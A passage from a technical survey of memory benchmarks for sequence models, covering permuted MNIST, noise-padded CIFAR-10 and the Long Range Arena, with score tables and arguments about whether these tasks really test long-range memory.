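| 2015 | Recurrent network started at the identity matrix | 97% | about 82% | Le and colleagues; Arjovsky and colleagues |
| 2015 | Unitary network | 95.1% | 91.4% | Arjovsky and colleagues |
| 2017 | MIST network | not tested | 95.5% | DiPietro and colleagues |
| 2018 | LSTM that also reconstructs earlier pixels | 98.4% | 95.2% | Trinh and colleagues |
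| 2018 | Transformer | 98.9% | 97.9% | Trinh and colleagues |
| 2022 | GRU with a delayed connection | 99.4% | 97.3% | *Gated Recurrent Neural Networks with Weighted Time-Delay Feedback* |
| 2022 | S4 | 99.63% | 98.70% | *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* |
| 2022 | S5 | 99.65% | 98.67% | *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* |
| 2022 | CCNN, a convolutional network | 99.72% | 98.84% | *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* |
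| 2026 | Pulse-based state space model | 99.62% | 98.51% | *LongSpike* |

Several of the best models don't face the memory test that a recurrent network does. The Transformer and CCNN can use the whole image when they classify it. So can the classifier that reached 98.0 percent accuracy from all 784 pixels, and shuffling the pixels makes no difference to its accuracy because it treats each one as a separate column of a table. Permuted MNIST is hard for a sequence model only to the extent that the model has to read the pixels one at a time.

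With the pixels in their original order, the top scores are now too close to rank. The difference between 99.65 and 99.72 percent is seven images out of 10,000, and the standard error of each score is five or six images. On permuted MNIST, CCNN leads S5 by 17 images, with a standard error of about 11 for each score. *Gated Recurrent Neural Networks with Weighted Time-Delay Feedback* describes the original task as essentially solved, and *LongSpike* counts both tasks as only moderately long-range. Many researchers have moved on to colour images of 1,024 pixels, and some to images followed by blanks or noise.

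Models still differ in the resources they need to reach high accuracy and in how reliably they reach it. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues report 95.5 percent on permuted MNIST for a network with 13,000 parameters and 96.3 percent for one with 36,000, compared with 92.9 percent for an LSTM with 270,000. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation* plots accuracy against the number of parameters instead of giving a single best score, and it does not claim a record. Its networks perform about as well as four specialised recurrent designs that all score between 96 and 97 percent. Its main evidence is that they outperform ordinary networks of the same size across the whole range of sizes. *ParalESN* (2026) compares accuracy with the amount of computation needed for networks whose recurrent weights stay at their random starting values.

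Training speed is another measure, and the GRU with a delayed connection reaches its best score on permuted MNIST in far fewer passes through the data than three other recent recurrent designs. The connection links each state directly to the one 65 steps earlier, so about a dozen jumps span the image. Accuracy was 94.6 percent without the connection, 96.4 percent with a delay of 20 steps, and 97.3 percent with a delay of 65. Delays between 50 and 150 steps worked about equally well, and longer ones did worse. *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling* (2026) likewise reports that a GRU that updates its state only at some steps learns permuted MNIST faster than an ordinary GRU and ends up more accurate.

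Differences between runs can be larger than differences between designs. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three runs for their larger network. In the same table, coRNN, a network of coupled oscillators, averages 95.0 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while the 2022 paper on the delayed GRU lists coRNN at 96.6 percent. Published LSTM scores on permuted MNIST range from 88 percent in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper to 95.1 percent in the results collected in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*. A new design that scores three points above a published LSTM result may only have beaten a weakly tuned LSTM.

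Some papers also use the familiar names for different tasks. *Breaking Chains with Trees* (2026) trains its recurrent networks on at most 256 steps, so each step must contain several pixels. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) crops the images to 25 by 25 pixels, which leaves 625 steps. *Robust and efficient enriched representation with intrinsic neuronal heterogeneity* (2024) uses only 3,200 training and 3,200 test images to save computing time. At 95 percent accuracy, the standard error on 3,200 test images is about 0.4 percentage points, almost twice that on the full test set.

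### Reasons to keep the tasks

The tasks take little compute. Networks with about 100 hidden units are enough for a respectable score, so a small group can train dozens of them and report the spread between runs. Researchers have also reported results on the same test images for a decade, and no synthetic task has a comparable record for so many kinds of model. That record is useful as long as readers check the set-up and the tuning of the older networks.

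Both tasks remain difficult for plain recurrent networks, though less so than the early results suggest. Such networks failed on the original pixel order in the experiments of Le and colleagues. On permuted MNIST, the simple recurrent network of DiPietro and colleagues, tuned with 50 random trials, reached 87 percent accuracy, only 2.5 points below an LSTM with the same number of parameters. One would expect this difference between the tasks if the blank rows at the end of the original images are the main obstacle. However, the two results come from different papers, so better tuning may account for part of the difference.

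Pixel-by-pixel MNIST is still useful for checking whether a training method can carry a signal across about 100 uniform steps. A failure on this task is informative, but a small improvement on 99.6 percent accuracy is not. Permuted MNIST is better suited to testing how well a network combines evidence that arrives in a scrambled order, though neither task measures a network's memory span.

Researchers who want to draw conclusions about memory from permuted MNIST can add the control of DiPietro and colleagues, a run on only the last 200 pixels, which takes about a quarter as many steps as the full sequence. Repeating it with the last 100 and 400 pixels would show where earlier inputs stop helping. Drawing several permutations would also help, because the number of the 96 most useful positions that land in the last 200 steps varies by chance, typically between 16 and 32, and a network with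 a short memory will do better when more of them land there.

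## What changes when images are padded with blanks or noise?

When an image fills the whole sequence, as in permuted MNIST, a model can score well from the pixels just before the answer. Researchers can prevent this by adding blanks or noise after the image and asking for the class only at the end. A model that remembers only recent inputs then has to guess. To succeed, a model has to remember the class it worked out, but not the whole image.

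Padding can make the task much harder even when it doesn't lengthen the sequence. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten equally common classes. In experiments from 2019, an LSTM that read these images pixel by pixel, over 1,024 steps, classified 59.7 percent of them correctly. This took little long-term memory, since an LSTM that saw only the last eight rows still reached 48.3 percent. In the padded version, the whole image arrived in the first 32 of 1,000 steps and random noise filled the rest. The LSTM then classified only 11.6 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent expected by chance.

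### Blank rows after shuffled digits

The simplest design pads with blanks. To test their warm-up method, Lambrechts and colleagues shuffled the pixels of MNIST images, as in permuted MNIST, but fed them in 28 at a time, so that an image takes 28 steps instead of 784. They then added N black rows, which makes the sequence 28 + N steps long and the gap exactly N. Because a network can read the image in so few steps, the demand on its memory depends almost entirely on N, which the experimenter can set to any value. The black rows are the easiest kind of filler, as in the copying task.

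### Noise after handwritten digits

*Dilated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) used noise instead. It padded pixel-by-pixel MNIST, in its original order, with 216 or 1,216 random numbers between 0 and 1, making sequences of 1,000 or 2,000 steps. The pixels lie in the same range, so a single input isn't always enough to distinguish a pixel from noise.

Without padding, ordinary gated networks did well on the digits, with a nine-layer LSTM scoring 98.7 percent and a nine-layer GRU 98.8 percent. With padding, no recurrent network learned the task at either length without skip connections, which link a state directly to one many steps earlier. A simple recurrent network with skip connections reaching back 256 steps did learn the task, but it did worse than without the noise.

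The paper's own design, the dilated recurrent network, scored almost the same with and without padding. Its first layer links each state to the previous one, and its second layer links each state to the one two steps back. The distance doubles with each layer, reaching 256 steps in the ninth, so information can cross the noise in a few long jumps.

The shortcut is easy to see in a variant with only three layers, whose links span 64, 128 and 256 steps. It works like 64 copies of one small network, each reading every 64th input. Each copy processes a sequence of 1,000 in about 16 steps, and three or four of those are noise, instead of 216. The variant still reached 93.5 percent. As with the neural sequence chunker on predictable filler, the number of padding steps can overstate how many updates the stored information must persist through.

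Convolutional networks process a fixed window of inputs instead of keeping a state. In the same experiment, the window of a ten-layer dilated convolutional network covered only the last 1,024 inputs. In a sequence of 2,000 steps, that window began at step 977, after the last pixel at step 784, so the network could only guess. Adding an eleventh layer doubled the window, and the network then did about as well as the dilated recurrent network.

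### Noise after colour photographs

Noise-padded CIFAR-10, the task on which the LSTM scored 11.6 percent, has become the most widely used of the three designs. The model receives the image one row per step, and each row has 32 pixels in three colours, or 96 numbers. The image takes 32 steps, and the gap is the remaining 968, each of which supplies 96 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model therefore receives about 30 random numbers for every number that belongs to the image. *Coupled Oscillatory Recurrent Neural Network (coRNN)* (2020) describes the noise as uniform rather than normal, so scores on noise-padded CIFAR-10 don't all come from the same kind of noise.

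Information is harder to retain through noise than through blanks. Suppose a unit sums its weighted inputs. Blank rows shift the total by the same amount for every image, which does no harm. Noise adds a different random amount at each step, and over 968 steps these amounts add up to about √968, or 31, times the size of a typical one. If the 32 image rows contribute amounts of similar size, their sum is at most about 32 times that size, even when they all push in the same direction. The noise therefore ends up about as large as the signal, unless the network blocks further input after the image or responds to patterns that noise rarely forms.

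The benchmark came with a network meant to solve it, the antisymmetric recurrent network, whose update is

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \varepsilon \tanh\big((W - W^{T} - \gamma I)\,h_{t-1} + V x_t + b\big)$$

Here ε is a small step size, so each step changes the old state only a little. The antisymmetric matrix $W - W^T$ makes this change mostly a rotation, which neither shrinks nor enlarges the state, and γ adds a slight decay. A version with an input gate scored 54.7 percent, and it still scored 46.2 percent when the researchers replaced the antisymmetric matrix with an ordinary one. The antisymmetric matrix therefore accounts for only about 8 points of the gated network's 43-point lead over the LSTM. The other 35 or so came from the rest of the design, probably from adding small changes to the old state.

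### Scores since 2019

*Gated Recurrent Neural Networks with Weighted Time-Delay Feedback* lists many of the later scores alongside that of its own network, a GRU with a delayed connection. *FlexConv* (2021) is the source of the scores for UnICORNN, a layered network of oscillators, and FlexTCN, a convolutional network. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues report the result for their SpatialRNN, whose units communicate through a medium where signals spread like waves. *ParaRNN* tested a block-recurrent Transformer, which updates a set of state vectors by attention. LEM (long expressive memory) is a gated network that works on several time scales.

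| Year | Model | Noise-padded CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pixel by pixel, no padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | LSTM | 11.6% | 59.7% |
| 2019 | Antisymmetric network with gate | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| 2020 | Lipschitz recurrent network | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| 2020 | coRNN | 59.0% | not given |
| 2021 | UnICORNN | 62.4% | not given |
| 2021 | FlexTCN, six blocks | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| 2022 | LEM | 60.5% | not given |
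| 2022 | GRU with a delayed connection | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| 2026 | Block-recurrent Transformer | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| 2026 | SpatialRNN | 57.8% | not given |

The best score appears to be 69.87 percent, set by FlexTCN in 2021. The next best is 68.91 percent, from a variant of the block-recurrent Transformer in *ParaRNN*. Neither model has to carry the image through 968 updates of a recurrent state. FlexTCN's convolutions can be as long as the sequence, so they can use the first 32 steps directly, and the Transformer updates its state once per block of inputs.

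Most of the recurrent scores are the best of several runs. *UnICORNN* (2021) is unusual in also reporting the spread: over ten retrainings, its network averaged 61.5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. The best of ten such runs should score about 62.3 percent, close to the 62.4 percent in the table. Gaps of about a point between designs therefore mean little.

The LSTM's 11.6 percent is also a poor baseline. With chrono initialisation, an LSTM scored 55.9 percent in the collected results and 56.7 percent in *ParaRNN*, both higher than the gated antisymmetric network's score.

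### More noise, same score

Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues tested whether noise was limiting these networks by varying the total sequence length between 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps, with three runs at each length. The SpatialRNN's accuracy on validation images did not depend on the amount of noise, which ranged from 18 to 968 steps. At the full length, the size of the network mattered a good deal.

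| Units | Parameters | Best accuracy at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5,277 | 45.6% |
| 40 | 6,977 | 50.8% |
| 56 | 10,953 | 54.1% |
| 88 | 21,209 | 57.2% |
| 152 | 50,937 | 57.8% |

Adding units raised the score by 12 points, while increasing the noise from 18 to 968 steps left it unchanged. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues conclude that their network is limited by how well it classifies images, not by forgetting. The larger networks could also store more, because all the extra units went into the part of the network whose contents don't fade. But the network is not losing the picture over time, since its score didn't drop as the noise got longer.

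The results in *FlexConv* are consistent with this. The paper uses a small network to generate each convolution's weights, and compares four kinds of generator in the same six-block design. The four scored 57.3, 67.4, 67.6 and 69.9 percent on noise-padded CIFAR-10 and, in the same order, 69.2, 74.8, 78.4 and 80.8 percent on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10. An ordinary image classifier that receives each photograph as a two-dimensional grid reaches 92.9 percent, 23 points above the best padded score.

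Noise-padded CIFAR-10 tests whether a network can carry information about the image across the noise, and a score near 10 percent means it failed. Among networks that succeed, a higher score mostly reflects better image recognition. Based on the published scores, the improvement from 57.8 to 62.4 percent may have come entirely from better image classification.

### The score without padding

The experiments lack a control in which the model reads the 32 rows and then answers, with no noise. The pixel-by-pixel scores can't replace it, because that task changes the format of the image as well as removing the noise. One simple GRU with a delay even scored higher with padding (59.8 percent) than pixel by pixel (57.2 percent). The SpatialRNN ablation comes close to this control but never uses fewer than 18 steps of noise, so it wouldn't reveal any damage done by the first few noisy inputs.

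With the control in hand, one can estimate how much a model retains. Let $A_0$ be its accuracy without padding and $A_N$ its accuracy after N steps of noise. Suppose it keeps its answer for a share r of the images and guesses among the ten classes for the rest. Then

$$A_N = r A_0 + (1-r)\cdot 0.1, \qquad r = \frac{A_N - 0.1}{A_0 - 0.1}$$

Two invented models show why this matters.

| | No padding | 968 steps of noise | Share retained |
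|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | 58% | 96% |
| Model Q | 76% | 62% | 79% |

On the benchmark as researchers now report it, Q wins by four points. It is the better classifier and the worse memory.

The control needs its own training run, since a network trained with noise has learned to answer at step 1,000, not at step 32. It also needs the same tuning, or the comparison will measure differences in tuning effort. Given UnICORNN's spread between runs, two single runs can differ by about 1.5 points by chance, so a loss smaller than that is not evidence of forgetting. r can exceed 1, because a recurrent network may use the first few noisy steps to finish processing the image. Running the task with a short stretch of noise as well would show whether this happens.

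The paper that introduces noisy MNIST also reports scores on the unpadded images, which serve as a control. Almost every network recognises the unpadded digits nearly perfectly, so a large drop after padding must come from the padding. For this reason, easy images make a better memory test than hard ones. But the networks that remember the digit through the noise all score about the same, so to tell them apart the tester has to keep adding noise until they start to fail.

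### An image that can start anywhere

In all three designs the image comes first, so a network can learn to store whatever arrives in the opening steps. This is the clock shortcut, which is available whenever the informative segment starts at a fixed time. *FlexConv* openly used this regularity. Its convolutions have a mask that determines which past inputs count most, and training normally starts with the mask centred on the most recent input. Centring it on the first input instead let a two-block network learn noise-padded CIFAR-10 much faster and raised its score from 67.1 to 68.3 percent.

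Starting the image at a random step would remove that advantage and put noise before the image as well as after it. At present, every network processes the image from a clean state, so it never has to keep its memory free during earlier noise or detect when that noise ends. In a sequence of 1,000 steps with a minimal gap of 400, the image could start anywhere from step 1 to step 569, and a single test set would give accuracy at gaps from 400 to 968.

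The difficulty padding adds depends on the filler. Blank rows add little, because the first row with any ink marks the start of the image. Photographs are harder to spot among random noise, but a network could learn to find them by their smoothness, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike in a photograph and are unrelated in noise. MNIST would need a filler other than random noise, because the blank top of each image gives about 112 zeros in a row, and random numbers between 0 and 1 never produce such a run.

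## Does a longer input need a longer memory?

Padding lengthens a sequence with inputs that carry no information. The Long Range Arena, the best-known benchmark for long sequences, instead uses naturally long sequences, such as whole film reviews and images. A model can score well on several of its tasks without relating distant inputs to each other, although researchers took a high score as evidence that a model can use distant inputs.

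### The Long Range Arena

By 2020, many Transformers used more efficient forms of attention, but their developers had mostly tested them on different data. In *Long Range Arena*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) tested ten of them and the ordinary Transformer on the same six tasks.

| Task | Input | Steps | Question | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Nested operations on digits, such as [MAX 4 [MIN 2 3] 1] | up to 2,000 | What is the result, from 0 to 9? | 10% |
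| Text | A film review, one byte per step | up to 4,000 | Is it positive or negative? | 50% |
| Retrieval | Two scientific papers, one byte per step | 4,000 each | Does one cite the other? | 50% |
| Image | A grey CIFAR-10 photograph, one pixel per step | 1,024 | Which of ten classes? | 10% |
| Pathfinder | A 32 by 32 drawing, one pixel per step | 1,024 | Does a dashed line connect the two dots? | 50% |
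| Path-X | The same at 128 by 128 | 16,384 | The same | 50% |

The rules excluded pretraining and gave the models no information about the two-dimensional shape of the images.

To show that the tasks need distant inputs, Tay and colleagues measured how far back and forward a trained Transformer looks. Their "required attention span" is the average distance between a step and the steps it attends to, weighted by attention:

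$$\text{span} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,|i-j|$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that step $i$ gives to step $j$. They averaged this over all the attention modules and 1,000 validation examples, and found a high span on every task. But a model that spreads its attention evenly over 1,024 steps, because it has not learned where to look, has a span of about 341. The Transformer they measured was not a good one either, with 64 percent on Text and 57 percent on Retrieval. Tay and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might need only shorter distances.

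All eleven models failed on Path-X, and their averages over the other five tasks lay between 46 and 55 percent. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) then reported far better results for S4, which averaged 86.1 percent over all six tasks and scored 96.4 percent on Path-X. No Transformer variant in the comparison averaged as much as 60 percent. The paper's first version had given S4 an average of 80.5 percent, and minor changes to the training settings account for the difference. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* reported an average of 87.4 percent for S5. These results seemed to show that state space models handle long-range dependence and Transformers do not.

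The original results already showed signs of another problem. On the Image task, the ordinary Transformer classified 69 percent of its training photographs correctly but only 42 percent of the test photographs. Linformer, one of the variants designed to use less computation, classified 97 percent of the training photographs correctly and 39 percent of the test ones. A model that can fit 97 percent of its training sequences has access to the pixels it needs, but it hasn't learned a rule that carries over to new images.

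### Pretraining on the task's own data

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, suspected that random starting weights put Transformers at a disadvantage. Before training a model on the labels, they trained it to fill in hidden parts of the same training sequences. They hid half of the pixels in the visual tasks, 15 percent of the characters in the text tasks and 10 percent of the symbols in ListOps. In another version, the model predicted the next input at each step. Neither version used data from outside the task.

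The first experiments used the same model sizes as Tay and colleagues. Pretraining the Transformer to predict the next input raised its average accuracy from 53.7 to 81.8 percent. The lower average counts Path-X as 50 percent because the model failed that task without pretraining. With pretraining, it scored 88 percent on Path-X. A further experiment used larger Transformers with rotary position embeddings, which encode the distance between two steps when the query and key are compared. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "pretrained" there refers to the version with hidden inputs.

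| Task | Transformer of 2020 | Larger Transformer, no pretraining | Larger Transformer, pretrained | S4, no pretraining | S4, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.4 | 47.9 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Text | 64.3 | 79.1 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| Retrieval | 57.5 | 82.3 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.7 |
| Image | 42.4 | 75.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Pathfinder | 71.4 | 76.6 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
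| Path-X | chance | 84.7 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Average | 53.7 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

The larger model and its position embeddings closed about 21 points of the 32-point gap between the Transformer and S4, and pretraining closed nearly all the rest. S4 gained less than a point. Pretraining still helped when Amos and colleagues gave both kinds of training the same amount of computation, so extra computing time does not explain the improvement.

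S4 keeps a practical advantage at extreme lengths. On Path-X, the Transformer could attend only within each block of 4,096 steps and its neighbouring blocks. On a version with 65,536 pixels, the Transformer was too computationally demanding to run, while pretraining raised S4's accuracy from 67.8 to 87.1 percent.

Amos and colleagues also examined the weights that pretrained S4 layers give to inputs at each distance. S4's standard starting values make these weights fade slowly, so distant inputs still affect the output. On Text, pretraining concentrated the weights more on nearby inputs, and the model scored higher.

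### Small windows are often enough

In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) brought the Transformer close to the best scores without a separate pretraining phase. They altered the photographs at random during training, shuffled the operands in ListOps, added easier examples to Pathfinder, and had the model fill in masked bytes while it learned the text tasks. The Transformer's average over the five tasks other than Path-X was 85.7 percent with these changes and 65.0 percent without them.

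They then asked how much of the benchmark needs distant inputs. They trained small convolutional networks in which each step combines only inputs within a fixed distance, called the reach. Information can travel further by passing through several layers, so the limit for the whole network is the reach times the number of layers. The network averages over all positions before giving its answer. The comparison model is MEGA, which combines attention with a decaying average and had the best published scores. The baseline for ListOps is 36 percent rather than 10, as explained below.

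| Task | Layers | Baseline | Reach 2 per layer | Reach 10 | Reach 30 | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 50% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 85.4% | 90.4% |
| Retrieval | 4 | 50% | 90.3% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Image | 6 | 10% | 46.6% | 70.3% | 83.6% | 90.4% |
| ListOps | 6 | 36% | 45.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Pathfinder | 6 | 50% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 72.3% | 96.0% |

With a reach of 2 and four layers, no byte can interact with a byte more than eight positions away. The network therefore processes a 4,000-byte review as 17-byte fragments, about three words each, and averages the results. This achieves 96 percent of MEGA's improvement over guessing. The average includes evidence from the whole review, but computing it requires only a running total, as in the adding problem, and the network doesn't have to relate the fragments to each other.

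Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that a reach of 30 generally comes fairly close to the best results, but this is too generous for Pathfinder. They report the network's 72.3 percent accuracy there as three quarters of MEGA's score, but guessing would give about half of that score. The network's margin over chance is only 48 percent of MEGA's. With six layers, its limit is 180 steps, or less than six rows of the image, which is too few to follow a line across the whole drawing. Pathfinder seems to need distant inputs, and Path-X probably does too. Miralles-González and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run Path-X, but the upper layers of Gu and colleagues' S4 learned filters spanning all 16,384 steps on that task.

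ListOps also has a shortcut, which is to guess the result from the outermost operation. The result is usually 0 for a minimum, usually 9 for a maximum, and most often 4 for a median. Always guessing this way gives about 36 percent accuracy, and several of the 2020 Transformers scored between 35 and 37 percent. Even a Transformer that reached 63 percent did no better than guessing when the outermost operation was a sum modulo 10, the only one of the four operations whose results are spread evenly.

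*Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers* also supports this reading. Transformers did better on the Long Range Arena when their attention had a built-in preference for nearby and smoothly varying inputs, with no added trainable parameters. Researchers still use the benchmark, however. For example, *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a modified Mamba that outperforms many other state space models on it.

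An average over these six tasks combines scores for detecting sentiment from short phrases with scores for tracing long lines. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that the top three of the original models depended on which tasks were chosen. BigBird had the best overall average but did not rank first on any single task.

### The same problem in language benchmarks

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, compared recurrent language models of up to a billion parameters with Transformers on the same training text. As controls, they also trained Transformers whose attention covers only the last 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens, while the ordinary Transformer had a window of 2,048.

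Papers on recurrent language models usually report an average over a set of common-sense reasoning benchmarks. Von Oswald and colleagues split these benchmarks into "global" and "local". They called a benchmark global if scores rose as the window grew from 4 to 64 tokens and no model with a window of 64 or less beat the full Transformer. Four benchmarks met both conditions, including LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and the reading tests RACE-M and RACE-H. The other eight were local. The table shows average accuracy for the models with a billion parameters, and adds a group of tests on retrieving information from a supplied text.

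| Attention window | Global set | Local set | Recall from the supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 31.2% | 49.6% | 11.9% |
| 64 tokens | 42.3% | 50.5% | 26.7% |
| 1,024 tokens | 45.7% | 51.4% | 40.8% |
| 2,048 tokens | 45.5% | 51.6% | 52.3% |

Making the window 512 times as long raises the score on the local set by two points. The usual average hides the difference between the groups. Hawk, a recurrent model whose state is a vector, scored 51.6 percent on the local set, the same as the full Transformer, but 41.2 on the global set and 25.0 on recall. Averaged over all twelve reasoning benchmarks, Hawk comes within 1.5 points of the Transformer, although it recalls less than half as much from the text.

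"Global" is a relative term here, since LAMBADA passages average only 78 tokens and the score on the global set rises by less than a point when the window grows from 256 to 2,048.

### The window sweep as a general method

The convolution experiment and the MesaNet controls use the same procedure, which works for any sequence task. The experimenter takes a model design that does well with full access to the input, trains separate copies that differ only in how far they reach across the input, and plots the score against that distance. The truncation test on permuted MNIST, which kept only the last 200 pixels, gives one point on such a curve.

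| Shape of the curve | Example | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High from the shortest reach | Retrieval: 90.3% at reach 2, MEGA 91.3% | The task does not need interaction between distant inputs |
| Near chance at every reach | ARC-Challenge (science questions): 24.8% to 28.2%, chance 25% | The task is too hard for these models, so the curve says nothing about distance |
| Rises, then levels off | LAMBADA: 24.6% at 4 tokens, 50.3% at 256, 48.9% at 2,048 | Inputs up to that distance help |
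| Still rising at the longest reach | Recall from the supplied text | The task rewards at least that much reach |
| Falls as the reach grows | Text: 90.3% at reach 10, 85.4% at 30 | Probably overfitting, since wider filters have more weights |

Reach has to be measured across the whole network. In a Transformer with 24 layers and a window of 64 tokens, each layer looks back 63 tokens, so information can travel 1,512 tokens. The limited-reach copies also need separate tuning, because a badly trained copy would make distant inputs look more important than they are.

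A high score at a short reach shows that the task can be done without relating distant inputs. A low score is weaker evidence that the task requires relating them, since a different design with the same reach might succeed. Miralles-González and colleagues recommend synthetic tasks like Pathfinder for future benchmarks, because the designer can adjust the distance they require. On a task with a short informative segment and uninformative filler, the designer knows in advance that the score will stay at chance for every reach shorter than the minimal gap.

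### Does distance belong to the task or to its layout?

In the Image task, vertically adjacent pixels are 32 steps apart only because each photograph is flattened row by row. Tay and colleagues found that adding a 3×3 convolution in front of their Transformer raised its accuracy from 42.4 to 75.3 percent. An ordinary image network given the grey photographs as grids reached 89.2 percent.

Wei (2026) argues more generally, in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, that long-range dependence depends on the task, the layout of its data and the kind of model that processes them. Wei calls the dependence a mirage if another layout and model remove it and also give a simpler rule that generalises better.

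The example is the multiplication of two binary numbers of n bits. If the numbers are written one after the other and given to a Transformer, which reads all positions in a single step, the problem is long-range, because a high bit of the product can depend on all the lower bits through a chain of carries. Wei instead lays the numbers out as a grid in which the cell in row i and column j holds the product of bit i of the first number and bit j of the second. Values move diagonally, one cell per step, into the first column, where products with the same place value add up. Each cell there keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell.

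In binary, 5 × 7 is 101 × 111. The totals for the places 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Carrying turns them into the digits 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which give 1 + 2 + 32 = 35. Each step involves only neighbouring cells.

A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It made no errors in tests at lengths up to 4,096 bits, with 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. Transformers, Mamba and a simple pointwise network learned the single step perfectly on the same grid, but all failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat the step many times.

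Two features of the set-up make the task easier for the network. The grid already contains the product of every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the encoding combines distant inputs before the network starts. The network was also trained on single steps, with the correct next grid as the target, so no error signal had to travel back through thousands of steps. It still has to preserve the carry through all of them, and 4,096-bit numbers took 4,106 steps. Wei does not count such step-by-step transmission as long-range dependence.

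By that definition, a recurrent network never faces long-range dependence, because each state depends only on the previous state and the current input. Yet simple recurrent networks fail on the x and y task at a gap of 10. Under this definition, the difficulty lies in retaining information over time rather than in connecting distant positions, and a memory test with a short segment measures that retention.

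There is also a direct argument that the need for memory in such a test does not depend on the layout. Suppose two sequences begin with x and y, are identical afterwards, and require different answers. If a model reads each input once and its state is the same for both sequences at any step during the gap, it receives the same inputs from then on and must give the same answer to both. A correct model therefore has to keep the two cases apart at every step of the gap, whatever its design and however it encodes each input. This kind of long-range dependence is real as long as the inputs arrive in a fixed order and the model cannot go back to them, and Wei does not claim that all long-range dependence is a mirage.

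A model that can look back at earlier inputs, such as a Transformer whose window covers the gap, only has to find the segment. Rearranging the sequence would also help, either by moving x next to the answer or by shuffling the steps so that part of a longer segment lands near the end. But the preprocessing must then store the early inputs until the later ones arrive, so the memory moves from the model to the preprocessing.

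## When a model fails, has it forgotten or never learned to remember?

A model that scores at chance on a memory test may have failed for any of three reasons. Its architecture may be unable to hold the information across the gap. The architecture may be able to, but training did not produce weights that do so. Or the model's state may still contain the information when the cue arrives, but the output layer cannot extract it.

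Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues distinguish three properties involved in holding information, which a recurrent network may have separately. A past state lies within the network's receptive field if it can influence the current state at all. It has lasting influence if the current state's sensitivity to it does not fall to zero as the distance between them grows. Information capacity is the amount of information that a state of fixed size and finite precision can store.

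Their copying experiment shows the difference. The models had to reproduce 20 bits at the end of sequences of up to 1,024 steps. The largest networks had 64 units and direct links to 15 earlier states, so they could draw on 960 stored numbers, far more than 20 bits require. Every input could also reach the output through the chain of states. Accuracy still fell as the sequences grew longer, and extra links only postponed the drop. The networks had enough capacity and connections, but the inputs' influence on the output did not last. The SpatialRNN kept an accuracy of about 99 percent at every length, with fewer parameters than all but the smallest of these networks.

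Whether an input has a lasting influence can depend on the model's weights as much as on its design. In the SpatialRNN, a number α for each block of units sets how fast the block's content fades, and at α = 1 it does not fade. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues trained α from random starting values on a copying task of 128 steps. Accuracy stayed at chance until α for one block came close to 1, and then rose quickly. The architecture could hold the symbols, but training took a long time to reach a value of α that did so. They therefore fix α at 1 for at least one block in their benchmark runs.

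### How much a recurrent state can hold

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured capacity directly by giving a network a list of 64 random numbers in a single step and asking for the list back some steps later. Networks with fewer than 64 hidden units made errors, and larger ones reproduced the list almost perfectly. The error curve was the same for simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and three other designs, which all stored about one number per hidden unit.

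This capacity does not seem to limit performance in practice. If it did, simple networks would beat gated ones of the same total size, because they spend fewer weights on each unit and so have more units. On text prediction, all the designs performed almost equally well for a given number of parameters. On two tasks that are hard to learn, counting brackets and adding numbers written as text, the simple networks did worst. Simple networks with one layer still solved both after a search through hundreds or thousands of training settings. Collins and colleagues conclude that gated networks owe their advantage almost entirely to being easier to train.

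Capacity does set a limit when the network cannot tell which input it will need. In *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Illium, Schillman and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to output the number that came p steps from the end of a random sequence. The sequence length varied between 10 and 15, so the network could not know when it would end and had to keep the last p numbers at every step. A simple recurrent network with one layer of n cells could do this up to p = n. With few exceptions, a network either reproduced the number at a given position clearly or did little better than always answering 0.5.

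When Illium and colleagues fixed the length at 10, a network with only two cells could also reproduce the first number. It could store that one number at a known time instead of keeping all ten, so whether two cells are enough depends on the timing of the task. The LSTMs did worse than the simple networks, although an LSTM cell can store more. Illium and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs needed much longer training.

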